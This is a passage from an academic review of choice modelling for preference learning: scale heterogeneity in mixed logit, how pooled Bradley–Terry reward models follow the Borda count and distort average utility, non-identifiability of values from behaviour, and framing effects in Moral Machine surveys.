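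The integral averages ordinary logit probabilities over all the weights the person might have. Kim and colleagues' Moral Machine model has this form, with a normal distribution for f. In 2000, Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train proved that a mixed logit with a suitable f can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes. In practice, most researchers choose a normal distribution, and many also assume that the weights are uncorrelated.

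The marketing researcher Jordan Louviere and others objected that much of the difference between people is in scale, so their weights should rise and fall together. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2010, combined the two ideas. In a simple version of their model, person n's weights are

βₙ = σₙαₙ

where αₙ is a list of normally distributed weights and σₙ is a positive number that multiplies all of them. A large σₙ means little noise. The logarithm of σₙ is normally distributed, so σₙ itself is lognormal. The full model has one more parameter, which controls how far σₙ also stretches a person's departures from the average weights.

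Fiebig and colleagues tried the model on ten surveys about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza deliveries, holidays and charge cards. In all ten, a model with a scale term had a better Bayesian information criterion (BIC) than a normal mixed logit. BIC penalises extra parameters more heavily than AIC does.

One of the pizza surveys shows what the scale term added. Of 328 people who each made 32 choices, about 8% chose the cheaper pizza whenever the prices differed, and about 7% chose the pizza with fresher ingredients whenever freshness differed. Fiebig and colleagues then asked what would happen if one of two identical delivery services switched to fresh ingredients and charged $4 more. The generalized model predicted that 8% of people would be almost certain to choose that service and 5% almost certain to avoid it. The normal mixed logit predicted hardly anybody at either extreme.

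The generalized model described the spread of behaviour better, but that does not show that σₙ measures noise. If someone always picks the cheaper pizza, a very large weight on price fits their choices whether they are unusually consistent, care a great deal about money, or follow a rule.

The best evidence that the model can detect scale heterogeneity comes from simulations. Fiebig and colleagues generated 80 data sets, half with scale heterogeneity and half without, and BIC identified the right kind of model in 68. But they drew tastes from a normal distribution in every data set, so any departure from normality had to come from scale. Real tastes need not be normally distributed. Fiebig and colleagues themselves wrote that scale heterogeneity is "observationally equivalent" to a particular pattern of differences in the weights. Many later users still claimed to have separated scale from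 taste, and Hess and Train list such claims from papers and referees' reports.

### Only the product can be estimated

Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that these claims are mistaken. In the logit formula, σₙ and αₙ appear only multiplied together, so choices can show, at best, how the products are distributed across people. Any split between the two comes from the distributions the researcher assumed for them. If scale is assumed to be lognormal and tastes normal, the model assigns to scale whatever variation looks more lognormal than normal.

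Hess and Rose demonstrate this with a Danish survey in which 2,197 travellers made 17,020 choices between routes that differed in time and cost. All four of these models let the time and cost weights be correlated:

| Assumed shape of the weights | Separate scale term | Free numbers | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | 5 | −9,654.0 |
| Normal | Yes | 6 | −9,347.3 |
| Lognormal | No | 5 | −9,326.7 |
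| Lognormal | Yes | 6 | −9,323.9 |

With normal weights, adding the scale term improves the log-likelihood by 307 points with only one extra parameter. Researchers had been treating gains like this as proof of scale heterogeneity. But the normal distribution was a poor choice here, because the fitted model without a scale term implies that about 37% of travellers prefer a longer journey. Lognormal weights always have the same sign, so a model that uses them implies that no traveller does. The product of two lognormal numbers is also lognormal, so the weights remain lognormal when a scale term is added. The gain falls to 3 points, which Hess and Rose attribute to simulation error. The lognormal model without a scale term also fits better than the normal model with one.

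The same data can also support opposite conclusions about scale. Three numbers describe how lognormal weights on time and cost vary: the variance of each weight's logarithm and the covariance between the two. A model with correlated tastes and a separate scale term uses four numbers, so many combinations of them produce the same variances and covariance. When Hess and Rose fitted a version in which only scale could produce correlation, scale accounted for all of the covariance, which implies that travellers differ greatly in how noisy their choices are. When they also let tastes be correlated, scale accounted for less than 1% of the covariance, which implies that travellers hardly differ in noise. The two versions had similar log-likelihoods, −9,326.5 and −9,323.9.

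Hess and Train give the example of a programme that promotes energy-efficient appliances with rebates and cheap loans. Suppose the weights people place on rebates and loans have a correlation of 0.3. People who respond strongly to one incentive may also respond strongly to the other, which makes the correlation more positive. People who dislike borrowing may prefer rebates, which makes it more negative. Differences in scale also make it more positive. The 0.3 could therefore come from a large scale effect partly offset by people who dislike borrowing, or from a general enthusiasm for incentives with no scale effect.

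A model with K weights has K(K − 1)/2 correlations, or 153 for the 18 features in Kim and colleagues' model. The usual form of the generalized model replaces them all with one number, the spread of σₙ. That number can reflect correlation from any source, so a statistically significant estimate doesn't show that people differ in scale. Hess and Train conclude only that if a model with all the correlations fits no better than the restricted one, the data are consistent with scale being the only source of correlation. The data could also be too sparse to reveal other sources.

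Hess and Train also object to how researchers use the model. Many follow Fiebig and colleagues in not applying σₙ to a person's general leaning towards an option, such as a reluctance to let a car swerve whoever is in its path. More noise would weaken that leaning along with everything else, so a model that exempts it does not represent scale heterogeneity.

Researchers who use scale-adjusted models have replied to some extent. In *Key Issues and Potential Solutions for Understanding Health Care Preference Heterogeneity*, Groothuis-Oudshoorn, Flynn and colleagues report on a 2017 symposium of health researchers. They argue that researchers should model both taste and scale, because two patients with the same preferences can seem to disagree when one is less engaged with the survey, and ignoring this can bias the estimates. Jay Magidson, a co-author, helped develop a model that sorts people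 into classes by taste and, separately, by scale.

However, they accept that the confound is "perfect" and that no method in use is certain to separate the two correctly. They argue that some splits are more plausible than others, and that theory, common sense and a second source of data can help researchers choose. That is reasonable, but it makes the split an assumption the researcher has to defend, as Hess and Rose say. Participants at the symposium also described respondents who were highly consistent in choosing combinations of outcomes that made no sense, so even a correct measure of consistency would not show that people had understood the questions.

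### Infants and pregnant women

Kim and colleagues gave infants and pregnant women as an example of related values, since a culture that values one highly should also value the other. Their model would represent this as a positive covariance between the two weights. Differences in scale would also produce a positive covariance, because the model gives everyone the same amount of noise. This is an inference from the mathematics, and nobody has shown how much of any correlation in the Moral Machine data comes from scale.

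The effect could be large. Suppose the values people place on infants and on pregnant women are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 30% of its average. If scale also varies by 30%, independently of both, the fitted weights have a correlation of about 0.48. The cause of this correlation matters little for prediction, but a researcher who concluded from it that people see infants and pregnant women as morally alike would be wrong.

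The other correlations can help show whether scale is the cause. Differences in scale affect all the weights together, so they would also link the weight on infants to the weight on doctors, and would have little effect on any weight that averages close to zero. If infants and pregnant women were the only pair with a clear correlation, scale could not be the main reason for it. If all the weights rose and fell together, the cause would remain unclear, because some people may place more importance than others on differences between potential victims.

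This matters most for people who think that every human life counts equally. Their weights on age, sex, fitness and social status would be close to zero, and so would the weights of someone who clicked at random. Dilemmas that set more lives against fewer, or humans against pets, can distinguish the two, because the egalitarian would answer them consistently. But a session of 13 dilemmas includes only two of each kind, so one visitor's answers give little evidence either way.

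### What can still be compared

Ratios of weights can be compared between groups with different amounts of noise, because noise scales every weight in a group by the same factor, which cancels out. In Allison's data, working in a more prestigious department made promotion less likely. According to the fitted weights, men needed about 6 extra articles to offset one more point of prestige, and women needed about 11. Different amounts of noise cannot explain that gap, but chance easily can, because the standard errors on the women's weights are large.

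If people's tastes differ, an average ratio still depends on how the researcher models those differences. In the Danish survey, a plain logit model valued an hour of travel time at 38 kroner. When Hess and Rose let people differ only in scale, the fit improved greatly but the value fell to 9 kroner. Hess and Train add that if the weight on price has a normal distribution, some people's weights will be so close to zero that the average of the ratios is undefined. They recommend a distribution that stays on one side of zero, or a model that estimates the distribution of the ratios directly. Differences in scale may matter less for these quantities than differences in taste. *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?* (2010) reports that leaving scale out of a model that already allowed for different tastes had little effect on estimates of what people would pay.

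Researchers can also use a heteroscedastic logit model, in which the size of the noise depends on recorded facts about the respondent or the question. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation*, a Dutch study, examines whether noise varies with the type of question and its place in the survey. If the order of the questions is random and all the weights shrink by the same proportion towards the end, fatigue is a much better explanation than respondents suddenly caring less about everything in the survey.

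Facts about the respondent are harder to interpret. If people with less education have smaller weights, they may find the questions confusing, or they may care less about the attributes the researcher listed. Hess and Rose accept this approach in principle but warn that the noise term can still pick up differences in taste that the model leaves out. They also suggest measuring people's engagement with the survey separately, which would add evidence other than the choices.

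Few researchers check for differences in scale. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a systematic review, covers 28 choice experiments on medical uses of AI. Twenty of them examined differences in preferences, but only one reported an analysis of differences in scale.

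## Fitting one utility model to people who disagree

Freedman and colleagues fitted one set of weights to the kidney choices of 289 people, and Agrawal and colleagues fitted one model to 15 million Moral Machine decisions. Developers usually train reward models on pooled answers too. If everyone had the same utilities, a pooled fit would recover them, except for their zero point and unit, which are arbitrary. If people disagree, the fit still gives each option a single utility, and it can predict well even if nobody has those utilities.

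### Utilities that belong to nobody

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three options and two groups of equal size. The options could be three kidney patients:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's utilities | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B's utilities | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

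Everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with noise of 1. Members of group A choose option 1 over option 2 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 0.993, and members of group B with probability 1/(1 + e⁶), or 0.002. A survey that pools the two groups finds the average of the two, 0.498. The last column shows the best fit of a single Bradley–Terry model when all pairs come up equally often:

| Choice | Group A | Group B | Pooled survey | Single model |
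|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 0.993 | 0.002 | 0.498 | 0.517 |
| 1 over 3 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.575 | 0.556 |
| 2 over 3 | 0.047 | 0.993 | 0.520 | 0.539 |

No single Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the pooled survey. In such a model, the odds of choosing 1 over 2 equal the odds of choosing 1 over 3 divided by the odds of choosing 2 over 3. The survey's last two rows give these odds as 1.35 and 1.08, respectively, so respondents should choose 1 over 2 about 55% of the time, but they do so slightly less than half the time. A mixture of Bradley–Terry choosers is therefore not, in general, a Bradley–Terry chooser.

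The single model's predictions are still within two percentage points of the survey on every pair, so a researcher who checked only the fit would find little wrong. But its utilities, about 0.22, 0.16 and 0, describe a person who hardly cares which option wins, while everyone in the survey cares a great deal. The model also ranks the options 1, 2, 3, which matches neither group A (1, 3, 2) nor group B (2, 3, 1). Because the model cannot represent two groups, it treats their disagreement as noise, and the fitted utilities shrink, as they do when a researcher leaves out an attribute that matters.

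Describing the options in more detail doesn't solve this, as Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) explain in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. They compare a reward model with an ideal forecast based on the true share of people who prefer each reply, and split the model's extra error into two parts. One part arises when the model's features don't distinguish between two replies, and it shrinks as the features become richer. The other arises when no set of scores can fit all the comparisons. It tends to grow with richer features, because a model that distinguishes more replies has more conflicting comparisons to fit.

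Suppose three groups of equal size rank replies A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the features can't distinguish A from C, the model has to predict an even split between them. Even if the features distinguish all three replies, no set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because they form a cycle.

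In experiments with preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot replies, Dong and colleagues found that the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Extra features can't make the best possible fit worse, because a scoring function could ignore them. The rise in error beyond that level therefore presumably came from how the models were fitted.

### Why pooled scores follow the Borda count

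*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that pooled scores rank options by Borda count, an option's average probability of being preferred to an alternative drawn from a given set.

The proof follows from the condition for maximum likelihood. Write σ(t) for 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), r(a) for the fitted score of option a, p(a, c) for the share of people who choose a over c, and D(c) for how often the researcher draws c as the alternative. If r(a) rises slightly, the log-likelihood of the comparisons between a and c changes in proportion to p(a, c) − σ(r(a) − r(c)), the gap between the observed share and the predicted one. At the best fit, these gaps cancel out for every option:

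Σ D(c) σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ D(c) p(a, c)

Both sums run over all alternatives c, and an option compared with itself counts as one half on each side. The right-hand side is the Borda count of a. The left-hand side is the function Σ D(c) σ(t − r(c)) evaluated at a's score, t = r(a). This function is the same for all options and always rises with t, so the option with the higher score also has the higher Borda count.

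If people choose without noise, an option's Borda count is the average, across people, of the share of alternatives each person ranks below it. This count does not depend on average utility, because someone who finds the option slightly better than the rest adds as much to its score as someone whose life depends on it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of the students who rate its replies come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. If 80% of students lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 units, mentioning it raises average utility by 3.2. But students prefer the reply without it in 80% of comparisons, so that reply gets the higher pooled score.

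The hidden difference between raters can also be the standard they apply. In a data set from Anthropic, raters judged half the pairs of replies by which was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the model trained on both.

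The theorem applies to models that can give each option any score, such as Freedman and colleagues' seven-score kidney model. Because everyone answered all 28 pairs, that model must rank the eight patients by how often people chose them. Their three-weight model can't give each patient any score, so the gaps between its predictions and people's choices cancel out for each attribute instead of each patient. Across all the pairs where the patients differ in age, it predicts exactly as many choices of the younger patient as people made. The pooled weight on age therefore reflects how often people chose the younger patient, which can differ from how much they cared about age on average.

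Pooled scores do sometimes rank options by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, this happens if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for every option. Moral disagreements probably rarely meet this condition. People who disagree about whether age should count will disagree about every pair of patients who differ in age, and may agree about the rest.

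### A ranking that depends on the questions

The Borda count includes D, so a pooled ranking depends on how often the researcher asks about each option. Suppose the researcher in Shirali and colleagues' example draws both members of each pair at random. Each draw gives option 3 with probability q, and options 1 and 2 share the remaining probability equally. The Borda counts of options 1 and 2 are then

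B(1) = (1 − q)/2 × (0.5 + 0.4979) + q × 0.5749

B(2) = (1 − q)/2 × (0.5021 + 0.5) + q × 0.5204

| Option 3's share of the draws (q) | B(1) | B(2) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5005 | 0.5014 | Option 2 |
| 0.04 | 0.5020 | 0.5018 | Option 1 |
| 1/3 | 0.5243 | 0.5075 | Option 1 |

When people compare options 1 and 2 directly, option 2 wins slightly more often. But option 1 beats option 3 57% of the time, compared with 52% for option 2. The more often option 3 comes up, the more this difference affects the ranking, and option 1 moves ahead of option 2 when option 3's share reaches about 0.037. This happens without anyone changing their mind, and collecting more answers in the same proportions would only confirm the new ranking. Yet option 2 has the highest average utility and would win a majority vote against either of the others.

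The same thing could happen on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two unnamed chatbots. Its leaderboard comes from a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the votes, and the site shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often than others. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that the ranking could be very sensitive to how often each chatbot is shown.

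### Middling options and offended minorities

In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, three groups of equal size judge summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count, because it beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons. The first two groups' strong preferences for long and short summaries cancel out in the votes, so the third group's mild preference determines the result. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion", though people who have to share one summary might consider it a reasonable compromise.

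Pooling is harder to defend in their example of an offensive reply. Everyone gives reply 1 a utility of 0.5. Nine people in ten slightly prefer reply 2 and give it 1, but the tenth finds it offensive and gives it −10. Reply 2 therefore has a lower average utility, −0.1, yet people choose it in 56% of comparisons, so it gets the higher pooled score.

To see how often such conflicts arise with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the American pollster Pew Research Center. They divided respondents by party and worked out each party's utilities from how often its members gave each answer. Changing how often each answer came up in simulated comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer for 136. For half of those 306 questions, shifting about 23% of the draws from some answers to others was enough to change the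 ranking.

In one survey question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda count, though it was only the second or third most common answer in each group. "Not at all likely", the most common answer among Republicans, had the highest average utility. But respondents were predicting their own behavior, and nobody needs to choose one answer for everyone. The example shows that rankings by Borda count and average utility can differ for realistic distributions of opinion, but not that either would leave anyone worse off.

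For most of the Pew questions, the Borda and average rankings agreed. Shirali and colleagues suggest this is because the parties often gave similar answers. The analysis also assigns everyone in a party the same utilities, so it can't detect conflicts within a party. Shirali and colleagues also trained a reward model on the pooled choices of three simulated groups, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. The model still agreed with the average utilities on 89.6% of test pairs.

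### Why anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average

A better method of fitting can't recover average utility from the same data if each answer is a single comparison and the researcher doesn't know who gave it. Suppose one person in ten prefers patient A to patient B by 10 units, and the other nine prefer B by 0.223 units. The first group almost always chooses A and the second chooses A 44% of the time, so A gets half of all the choices even though A's average utility is 0.80 units higher than B's.

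If we swap the two patients, B's average utility is higher by 0.80, but A still gets half of the choices. The researcher sees an even split either way, and a million more answers would also split evenly, so no method can identify from these choices which patient has the higher average utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled answers do not, in general, reveal which option has the highest average utility, using an example in which people choose without noise. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to every choice model in which the probability changes smoothly with utility. One of their proofs replaces 99% of people with others who are indifferent between all the options, and multiplies the utilities of the remaining 1% by 100. Every option's average utility stays the same, but 99% of the answers are now random. As the indifferent share grows and the remaining utilities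 are scaled up to match, the data approach pure chance, whichever option has the highest average. Researchers can do better if they know which answers came from the same person.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues calculate how much this lack of information can reduce average utility. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β is the scale. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility that any option offers, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that the method achieves only half of the highest average utility in the worst case.

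If each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For the Borda count, and so for pooled scores, they prove that the distortion is higher than this but no higher than its square:

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 | Limit for any method | Upper bound for Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
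| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25.0 |

The limit comes from a case much like the two kidney patients. Suppose β is 5 and 1% of people give one special option a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The other 99% give the special option 0 and all the others 0.004. Every comparison then splits evenly, so a method can only guess which option is special, even though the special option's average utility is 0.01, about 2.5 times that of any other. The minority's preference is 250 times as strong as the majority's, but because the S-shaped curve flattens out, it moves the choice probability only about 100 times as far from one half.

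A voting method called maximal lotteries achieves the lowest possible distortion. It picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative would beat the pick more than half the time on average. Pooled scores can produce far more distortion, growing exponentially with β, when developers also limit how far training may move a chatbot from its original behaviour.

These ratios depend on where the utility scale has its zero. Adding 1 to all the utilities would reduce the ratio in the example from 2.5 to 1.006. The ratios also describe cases that Gölz and colleagues constructed to be as bad as possible, and most of the Pew questions are very different from those cases.

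### The case for the Borda count

All these comparisons treat average utility as the goal, which assumes that one person's utilities can be compared with another's. In Shirali and colleagues' first example, option 2 has the highest average only if the two groups' utilities are in the same unit. Suppose members of group B care half as much as their fitted utilities imply, and their choices have half as much noise as group A's. Their utilities are then 1.5, 4.5 and 2, but they make the same choices as before. The averages become 3.75, 2.75 and 3, so option 2 falls from first place to last.

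Shirali and colleagues give an argument for using the average. People's choices don't determine the zero point of their utilities, so, they argue, a good rule for combining utilities should rank the options the same way wherever those zero points lie. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's utilities do this, which rules out choosing whatever is best for the worst-off group. But choices don't determine the units of people's utilities either, and the same reasoning would rule out the plain average. They accept that how to combine people's preferences is "inherently a social and policy question".

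An older argument for weighted sums is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. If a society's preferences between risky prospects satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so somebody still has to decide how much each person counts. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise such a sum while limiting the harm to any person or group.

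The Borda count doesn't need comparable utilities, because each comparison counts as one vote, however strongly the voter feels. This works against the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but it also stops a few fanatics from overruling everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues likewise warn that catering to the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences and that its result depends on which options are on the list. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. With 4 points for first place, 3 for second and so on, x wins with 6 points to y's 5. If we remove u and v, which had no chance of winning,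 y wins by 3 points to 2.

A committee that adopted the Borda count could debate these weaknesses and agree on the list of options in advance. In a pooled fit, the survey designer chooses the options and how often each one appears, perhaps without realising that these choices affect the result.

### How moral models combine people's views

Published models of moral choice combine people's views at different stages. Freedman and colleagues pooled all the answers before fitting their model. Kim and colleagues estimated weights for each Moral Machine visitor along with the group's mean, so they can report average weights, provided that the noise in everyone's choices is the same size.

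Noothigattu and colleagues wanted a driverless car to resolve dilemmas by vote. They used 18,254,285 Moral Machine comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. For each person, they fitted a model in which an outcome's utility is a weighted sum of its features plus normally distributed noise. They then merged these models into one summary model of the same kind. In each dilemma, the summary model assigns a probability to every ranking of the available outcomes. The system treats these probabilities as the shares of voters who hold each ranking and applies a voting rule to them.

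Noothigattu and colleagues prove that it hardly matters which voting rule the system uses. The Borda count, plurality voting and any other rule that treats all voters and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support, will place the option with the highest utility in the summary model first or tied for first. The researchers regard this as a satisfying answer to the problem of choosing a voting rule.

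The result depends on the summary model, though, which gives each outcome one typical utility plus independent noise of equal size. Real disagreements can take forms this model can't represent, such as the cycle where two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The most consequential choice is therefore how to merge 1.3 million individual models into one, which happens before any vote.

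## Separating values from errors, framing and changes of mind

A random utility model assumes that people try to choose the option they value more but sometimes make random errors. Errors can also be systematic, as when people are swayed by the wording of a question, avoid responsibility, or say what sounds good. Once a model allows for such errors, very different values can explain the same choices.

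### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into two parts. The reward R gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner p turns a reward into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and looks for a pair that satisfies

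p(R) = π

If the planner is unrestricted, any reward fits the policy π, because that reward can be paired with a planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

Suppose Nora has the weights from the kidney survey and never slips. These four descriptions all give the same answers to the 28 pairs:

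| What Nora wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Her fitted utilities | Picks the patient with the higher utility |
| The same utilities with the signs reversed | Picks the patient with the lower utility |
| Nothing, since every outcome is worth 0 | Follows a fixed list of answers |
| To give exactly the answers she gives | Picks whatever answer she wants most |

A hospital that maximised the reward in the second row would give each kidney to the patient Nora would put last.

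The logit model has the same ambiguity. Doubling both the weights and s, the size of the noise, leaves its probabilities unchanged, and so does multiplying both by −1. A chooser with negative s usually picks the option they value less. The only reason software never returns a negative s is that the modeller assumed s is positive.

### Whether simplicity picks out the true pair

When several theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes out an object. By that measure, Nora's values and their opposite are about equally simple. A program that looks for the lowest number is as short as one that looks for the highest, and adding minus signs to a list of weights makes it almost no longer.

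The last two descriptions in the table are close to the simplest possible. Any program that contains a planner and a reward can produce the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A fixed list of answers needs only the behaviour and a few extra lines of code.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than these, though they call their arguments for this "mostly qualitative". A realistic planner has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that centuries of work on rationality haven't produced a simple procedure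 for separating wants from mistakes.

This part of the argument is weak. The true pair may be complicated because human behaviour is complicated, but it could still be the shortest way of generating that behaviour. The same reasoning would count against physics, since a physicist could replace any set of laws with a list of the events they produce while adding little complexity. The sign reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture, though, because even if the true pair were the simplest of all, its opposite would be about as simple.

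### What modest assumptions can settle

Nobody believes that Nora wants kidneys to go to the patients she rejects, and three assumptions exclude this and the other odd descriptions of her choices. If people usually pick the option they value more, her utilities can't have the opposite signs. If she cares at all who gets the kidney, her reward isn't zero everywhere. And if she cares what happens to the patients, she isn't just trying to give particular answers. A logit model with positive noise, some non-zero weights and utilities based on patients' attributes builds in all three assumptions.

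Armstrong and Mindermann would not object to using such premises, which they call "normative assumptions". They hope that a minimal set, together with enough data, will make it possible to infer the rest. They note that people constantly judge each other's motives and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions. Their result is compatible with knowing what Nora values, as long as some of that knowledge comes from a source other than her choices.

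Ordinary cases are harder. Suppose Moral Machine visitors spare a doctor over a homeless person. They may value the doctor's life more, or they may value both lives equally but have a prejudice they would disown. Both explanations satisfy all three assumptions. People's shared sense of what counts as an error may not settle such cases either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

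A wrong model of people's errors can lead to wrong conclusions about their values. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard models of behaviour as wrong in most applications. It cites experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward and a more accurate model reduced them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training AI with human feedback, likewise cites work in which modelling people's systematic irrationality improved the inferred reward. Better models of error help, but someone still has to decide what counts as an error.

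### Forced choices and equal treatment

The Moral Machine did not offer the option of treating both groups equally. Bigman and Gray tested the effect of adding this option in a study of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. They asked how self-driving cars should be programmed, with one question for each attribute. A random half had to choose, for example, between saving men and saving women. The other half could also answer that the car should treat men and women equally.

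Among people who had to choose, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of those who had the third option took it. A logit model would turn the first figure into a utility gap of about 2.0 in favour of women, among the larger gaps in this kind of research, yet almost nobody wanted a car to act on that preference. A weak preference that only breaks ties can produce the same percentage as a strong conviction, because people who have to choose will use whatever preference they have.

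The third option also sounded more attractive because it didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study in which this option said the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but for lawfulness, 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, over one that also considered age, gender and status.

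In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine's designers, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, point out that the change of wording reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. They suggest that fewer people would choose the same policy if it were described as an option to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They also argue that Moral Machine visitors could have ignored age. If millions had done so, age would have ranked last among the nine attributes.

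Their best evidence comes from sliders that visitors could use after answering 13 dilemmas. Each slider ran between two extremes, such as saving the young and saving the old, and the midpoint meant that the attribute should not count. The slider answers of 585,531 people showed the same strong preferences as the dilemmas, for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and legal over illegal crossing. For gender and fitness, where the dilemmas had shown only weak preferences, the most common slider position was the midpoint. The two methods clearly conflicted only on social status, where people favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often chose the midpoint on the slider.

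These results partly support both sides. A utility model of the dilemmas would misrepresent the views on status that people endorse, and it would give some weight to gender even though the most common explicit view is that gender shouldn't count. For age, the slider results support the Moral Machine. But each slider started at an estimate based on the person's earlier answers, and this may have kept some people's final answers near that estimate. The pattern was the same among people who moved the slider in question, though their answers may also have been closer to the estimate than they would have been from a neutral start.

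Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, tested specific ways a car could treat people equally when it has to hit someone. They gave 102 people a third option, which was either to stay on course, choose at random or alternate between the two kinds of victim. People chose this impartial option in 90% of the gender dilemmas and 74% of the status dilemmas, but in only 41% of the age dilemmas. In Bigman and Gray's two studies, the figures for age were 77% and 61%. The samples differ, but support for ignoring age seems to depend heavily on how researchers describe it.

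Staying on course was the most popular rule, at 76%, compared with 67% for random choice and 61% for alternation. A two-option survey would record these forms of impartiality differently. It would describe someone who always lets the car stay on course reasonably well, with a large weight on the car's lane and none on gender, but someone who answers at random because they think the car should choose that way would look inattentive.

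Awad and colleagues also mention the possibility that the two methods bring out different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences" that people haven't yet settled. In that case, neither survey would be mismeasuring a preference people already had.

### The same question a week later

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran up to five sessions per participant over as long as two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of kidney patients, each patient described by eight attributes, and chose one patient from each pair. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the layout each time so that participants wouldn't recognise them. The results cover the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

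On average, 6% to 20% of answers, depending on the pair, differed from the person's most common answer. That is more inconsistency than it may sound. If someone gives their less common answer 20% of the time, any two of their answers have about a 32% chance of disagreeing (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Someone who answered by tossing a coin would average only 34% to 38% on this measure, not 50%, because one side usually comes up more often in six to ten tosses.

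People were most consistent when seven attributes favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. They were less consistent when their fitted weights implied a close call, when they used more attributes, and when they took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is more than random noise because it is related to how people deliberate. The link with close calls doesn't show this, because a logit chooser whose weights never change will also switch most often between patients with nearly equal utilities.

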